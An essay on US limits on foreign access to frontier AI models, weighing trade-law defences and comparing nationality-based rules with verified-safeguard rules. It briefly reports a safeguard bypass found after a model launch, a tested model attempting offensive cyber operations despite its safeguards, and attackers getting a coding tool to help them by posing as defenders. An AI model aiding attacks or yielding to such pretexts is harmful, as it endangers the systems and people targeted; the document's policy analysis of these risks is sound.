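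Joint testing also has limits. According to Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, yet the bypass that worried Commerce became known within three days of the launch. Adding a second institute makes someone more likely to find a flaw in time, but doesn't guarantee it.

The UK would have had almost no GATS claim against the order or the request. AISI is a customer when it uses an American model, and its own testing is probably not a service under the treaty, because it tests as a public authority and does not compete with commercial suppliers.

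A private British company that sells safety tests to American laboratories is in a better position because it is a service supplier. If the United States let a Canadian testing company use a model but refused a comparable British one, the UK could bring an MFN claim without having to show that the United States had made a commitment on testing. This could become important, since developers increasingly rely on independent evaluators, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

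The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models and require access to them, a legal power that the UK lacks. An American order could forbid a developer to give the access that EU law requires. The developer might then find it easiest to stop offering the model in Europe.

### Access as a reward for safety rules

Some proposals would use access to AI to persuade countries to adopt safety rules. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe suggests that a group of states regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with others, and use tools such as export controls on AI hardware and cloud computing to stop non-members from undercutting them. In June 2026, according to Chatham House, G7 governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced models. It is unclear whether the scheme would have required partners to adopt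 safety rules.

Suppose the United States offers a hosted model to businesses in any country that passes a safety law and admits inspectors. Korea accepts and Brazil refuses. The offer mostly avoids the MFN rule in the GATS, because that rule gives Brazilian customers no rights. The treaty does protect Brazilian-owned service companies operating in New York, so the United States would have to be more careful with them. It could avoid most of that risk by applying the condition only to customers abroad.

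Chips would be harder to defend as a reward, because MFN for goods covers exports as well as imports. If the United States sold chips freely to Korea but not to Brazil, it would probably need an exception. Access to a hosted model is also more secure to offer than chips, because the developer can monitor use and withdraw access if a country breaks its promises.

The United States could instead reward Korea by admitting Korean AI services and keeping out Brazilian ones. That would be a clear MFN problem, because the GATS requires a member to treat like foreign services equally, "immediately and unconditionally". Two other articles might help justify this, but neither fits well.

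Article V lets members give each other better terms in an economic integration agreement. The agreement must have substantial coverage of service sectors, judged by the number of sectors, the volume of trade and the modes of supply, so an agreement about AI alone would fail. The United States could add an AI chapter to a broad trade agreement with Korea, but the two countries could not use it to close an open market to Brazil, because Article V also forbids the parties to raise their overall barriers against outsiders in the sectors covered.

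Article V would also leave a serious gap in a scheme meant to favour trusted countries, because some companies owned by outsiders would qualify. A Chinese-owned company that is incorporated in Korea and does substantive business there is generally entitled to the same treatment under the agreement as other Korean companies.

Article VII, on recognition, is more promising because it concerns standards. If the United States required every hosted model to pass a security test and accepted certificates from AISI, it would have to give Brazil a chance to qualify too. Governments negotiating a recognition agreement must also tell the WTO early enough for others to express interest before substantive talks begin, which would be awkward for a confidential G7 scheme.

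A Brazilian developer could also have its model tested in London. If the United States refused the resulting certificate only because the developer was Brazilian, it would probably be using recognition to discriminate. This limit on refusals is good for safety at the company level, since a careful developer can qualify even if its government has done nothing. But it also weakens the scheme's pressure on governments, because Brazilian companies would gain access to the American market without Brazil passing a safety law.

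Access to frontier models may not be worth much to some countries. When a member of parliament asked whether Singapore needed continued access, its digital ministry answered that such access helps with advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these are a small share of demand. It said capable models were already available for most uses (MDDI 2026). A government with this view is unlikely to accept foreign inspectors in return for a slightly better model for everyday tasks, though it might accept them for a model that protects its power grid.

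Partners also have to believe the access will last. A safety law takes years to pass and is hard to undo, whereas Commerce cut off access to two models in an evening. An access-for-safety agreement could include a guarantee of the kind Woodward and Rogoyski recommend, specifying what evidence would justify a suspension and how soon the two governments would review it.

### Trade limits on countries outside an agreement

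*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions, rather than individual companies, for their oversight of AI. Members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export inputs such as specialised chips to those jurisdictions. A country that wanted to trade normally would therefore have a strong reason to regulate its AI developers.

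The best-known precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It required members to stop importing the main chemicals from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them. A non-member could still trade if the members found that it complied with the controls. By 2009 every country in the United Nations had joined, and no government appears to have challenged the trade limits at the GATT or the WTO.

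The protocol's trade limits probably helped persuade countries to join, because a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and customers. Countries also had other reasons to join. Developing countries had more time to comply and received money from a special fund, and companies were developing substitutes for the banned chemicals. An AI agreement that copied only the trade limits would leave out much of what made the protocol attractive.

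AI use would also be harder to check at a border than banned chemicals, because a customs officer can test the gas in a cylinder but can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a washing machine. The Montreal Protocol's members faced a similar problem with products made using the banned chemicals but not containing them, such as some electronics. In 1993 they decided that restricting imports of those products was not feasible. The proposal to ban goods whose supply chains include uncertified AI resembles those abandoned restrictions much more than the limits that worked.

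The legal difficulty depends on what the members refuse to trade:

| Limit on a country outside the agreement | Main legal problem | Most plausible defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing to serve its customers with hosted models | Usually none under the GATS | None needed, except for some foreign-owned suppliers |
| Refusing to sell it AI chips | The GATT's ban on export restrictions, and MFN | Protection of life or health, or security if there is an emergency |
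| Blocking its hosted AI services | MFN, and any commitment that covers the service | Public order, or protection of life or health |
| Blocking goods made with its AI | The GATT's ban on import restrictions, and MFN | Protection of life or health, but with difficulty |

*US – Shrimp* (1998) gives some idea of how a panel would apply the general exceptions. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles. The Appellate Body accepted that the ban served a legitimate conservation aim, but ruled against it under the chapeau, the part of the exceptions that forbids unjustifiable discrimination. The United States had required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. It had also excluded shrimp caught with the approved equipment if the shrimp came from an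 uncertified country.

The United States then revised its rule to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness and made serious efforts to negotiate with the countries it had neglected. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised version. A group of countries could follow this example by accepting different safety systems that achieve similar results and inviting all countries to join on comparable terms.

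This is a problem for a scheme that certifies only jurisdictions. A developer in an uncertified country might pass every safety test and still lose its customers, much like the fishing boat with the right equipment. The members could answer that a test measures a model's current behavior, and that only a government can make sure the developer keeps its weights secure in the future. That may be a good argument for the most dangerous models, but not for a translation tool.

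Under *US – Gambling*, a government does not have to try negotiation before it can call a ban necessary. But given the shrimp ruling, if the members negotiated with India and ignored Brazil, a panel could count that difference against them under the chapeau even after accepting that the ban was necessary.

The security exception would rarely cover a whole agreement of this kind. A country that declines to join has not caused an emergency in international relations, and the earlier panels would not have treated worry about its AI as enough. But the exception also covers action under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security, even without an emergency. If the Security Council ordered all states to stop supplying dangerous AI to certain countries, WTO members could comply without fear of losing a trade dispute. The Council's 2004 resolution requiring every state to control exports related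 to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons could serve as a model. However, any permanent member, including China and the United States, could veto an AI resolution.

Governments could also ask the WTO for permission in advance. Participants in the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme meant to keep out diamonds that finance rebel wars, trade rough diamonds only with each other. In 2003 WTO members waived the GATT duties that this practice might breach. Members could waive GATS duties for AI in the same way. A waiver formally needs the support of only three-quarters of members, but they normally decide by consensus, so a large country excluded from an AI scheme could probably block it.

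### Allied reactions and moves to other models

The order caused considerable alarm. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited it before the G7 summit as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*. In the House of Lords, one member predicted further restrictions on American models and called for a British model. The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, called the order "an effective advertisement" for countries to build their own AI.

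It is much harder to show that the order changed what governments did. In the same Lords debate, the minister cited £1.6 billion of investment in British AI (£500 million for companies and £1.1 billion for hardware) but did not present it as a response to the order. RUSI mentions a European package on technological sovereignty and a group including BAE Systems and Thales UK that announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Both came at about the same time as the order, but governments and large companies usually need more than a few days to prepare such initiatives. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model also discussed by RUSI, dates from February.

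CEPA says that Chinese competitors were gaining ground. That is plausible, but Chinese models were already popular because they were cheap and downloadable. No published figures appear to show how many foreign customers changed suppliers because of the order, and measuring this would require separating the effect of eighteen days in June from a trend already under way.

Few countries could replace American models with their own. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the leading models grows by a factor of between two and three and a half each year, and that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power for developing and running them. For most governments, the realistic alternative is an open-weight model. A senior AISI official said in June that such models might be only five to seven months behind the leading ones (Figueiredo 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source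 AI closes gap with frontier models*).

A move to open weights could make safety coordination harder. In the joint test of Kimi K3, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. A developer can close the account of a customer who misuses a hosted model, but nobody has that control over a copy on a private server. Gomes argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative may push people towards such hidden uses. Gomes cites as evidence a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of controlled chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that their staff used prohibited AI tools.

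That evidence makes displacement believable, but it does not measure the effect of limiting hosted models by nationality, because the smugglers were evading hardware controls and the employees were evading their own bosses. Gomes also proposes building safeguards into chips, with an international body that would do some of what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. If that worked, governments could worry less about who held a model's weights. But replacing the older chips would take years, and the proposal must address the risk to civil liberties.

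Retaliation has been limited so far, and no ally appears to have responded to the order with a trade measure. China has held talks on limiting access to its own models, but it is uncertain whether they were a response to the order.

Chatham House argues that unpredictable American limits make it harder for governments to agree on measures such as information-sharing and emergency channels. But according to AISI, the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety on 30 June, the day the controls ended. Unreliable access to American models may give other countries more reason to cooperate with each other while making cooperation with Washington harder.

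### The case for using nationality

The best argument for a nationality-based limit is speed, since an is-informed letter takes effect at once. If a flaw in a model's safeguards would let a hostile state break into hospitals, officials may not have time to examine each customer. A mistake could also be permanent because, as Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, a government cannot un-export a capability once it has spread. If officials wait for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous, they may act too late.

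A broad rule is also easier to write because officials do not have to judge whether a model gives an attacker something new, which would require detailed knowledge of every competing model, or whether a particular user is honest. Limiting access by nationality also has a practical appeal, because American police can investigate and arrest someone in Ohio much more easily than someone in a country that refuses to cooperate.

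The June order is weak evidence for these advantages. The rule was easy to write, but Anthropic could not apply it because it did not know its customers' nationalities. The R Street Institute adds that an ordinary account required little more than an email address, that people can disguise their location, and that nothing in the order stopped an American from passing answers to a foreigner. Even a developer that checked passports would not know what its customers did with the answers.

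Nationality is also a weak guide to danger. Limiting access to Americans would exclude a nurse in Toronto and a British official testing the model for flaws, but admit an American criminal. A foreign intelligence service could set up a company in Delaware and count as American. To catch this, the developer would need to check who controlled the company and why it wanted the model, which matter more than nationality.

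Developers already run such checks. OpenAI put government and commercial applicants through the same vetting for its GPT-5.4-Cyber model, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Anthropic released its September model in two forms. Fable 5.1 was for general use and blocked some dangerous tasks, while Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards and was available directly only to vetted people and organisations. But each company sets its own terms. RUSI asks who decides the levels of access, on what published criteria, and what applicants can do if they are refused.

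The American government has not answered those questions in public either. It shares its testing framework only with participating companies, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could instead publish a control with technical thresholds once it has identified the capabilities that concern it. Some test details would have to stay secret because a precise list of what a test looks for could help an attacker, but a government can still publish the standard.

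### One rule, written two ways

In substance the June order said:

> No developer may give a foreign person access to a covered model without a licence.

A rule based on verified safeguards might say:

> No developer may give any customer a covered model's unrestricted cyber functions until an accredited assessor has verified the customer's identity, purpose and security. Customers and assessors from any country may qualify on the same published terms. The government may suspend those functions for everyone for up to 14 days while it investigates a serious flaw.

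The two rules would treat the same users quite differently:

| User | Nationality rule | Safeguards rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, testing the model in London | Needs a licence | Qualifies if it meets the security standard |
| A Japanese consultancy's branch in New York | Needs a licence, unlike its American rivals | Meets the same test as its American rivals |
| A student in Boston on a visa, writing an essay | Needs a licence | Uses the safeguarded version |
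| An American hospital with badly protected accounts | Has access | Must improve its security first |
| A Delaware company that secretly works for a foreign spy agency | Has access | Loses access if the assessor discovers the connection |

The change removes most of the legal risk, because the second rule works like a safety test for all models and does not distinguish by origin. Japan could still complain if assessors accepted only American identity documents, or approved local companies in a week and foreign ones in a year. The United States would then have to defend how it applied the rule, which is much easier than defending a ban on an ally's companies.

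If the United States did need an exception, it could point to a close connection between the restricted functions and the harm it wanted to prevent, without having to claim an emergency in its relations with Japan. It could use the military supply clause of the security exception to keep a separate, narrow ban on a missile contractor working for the Chinese army.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone for the first 14 days of the June order, so an order to pause them for everyone would have stopped the same use just as quickly. This rebuts much of the argument about speed. A pause for everyone would also have avoided treating allies as a special danger. However, Commerce's export powers do not cover Americans using a model at home, so the government would probably need a new law. Anthropic says it supports a power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in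 statute.

The safeguards rule would be slower and more expensive in ordinary times. Developers and assessors would have to check thousands of organisations, and small organisations might give up. Some attackers would get through. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group got Anthropic's coding tool to help it by claiming to be doing defensive security work, and an assessor could believe the same claim. But unlike a passport check, the safeguards rule would let the assessor ask for evidence and the developer watch what the customer did afterwards.
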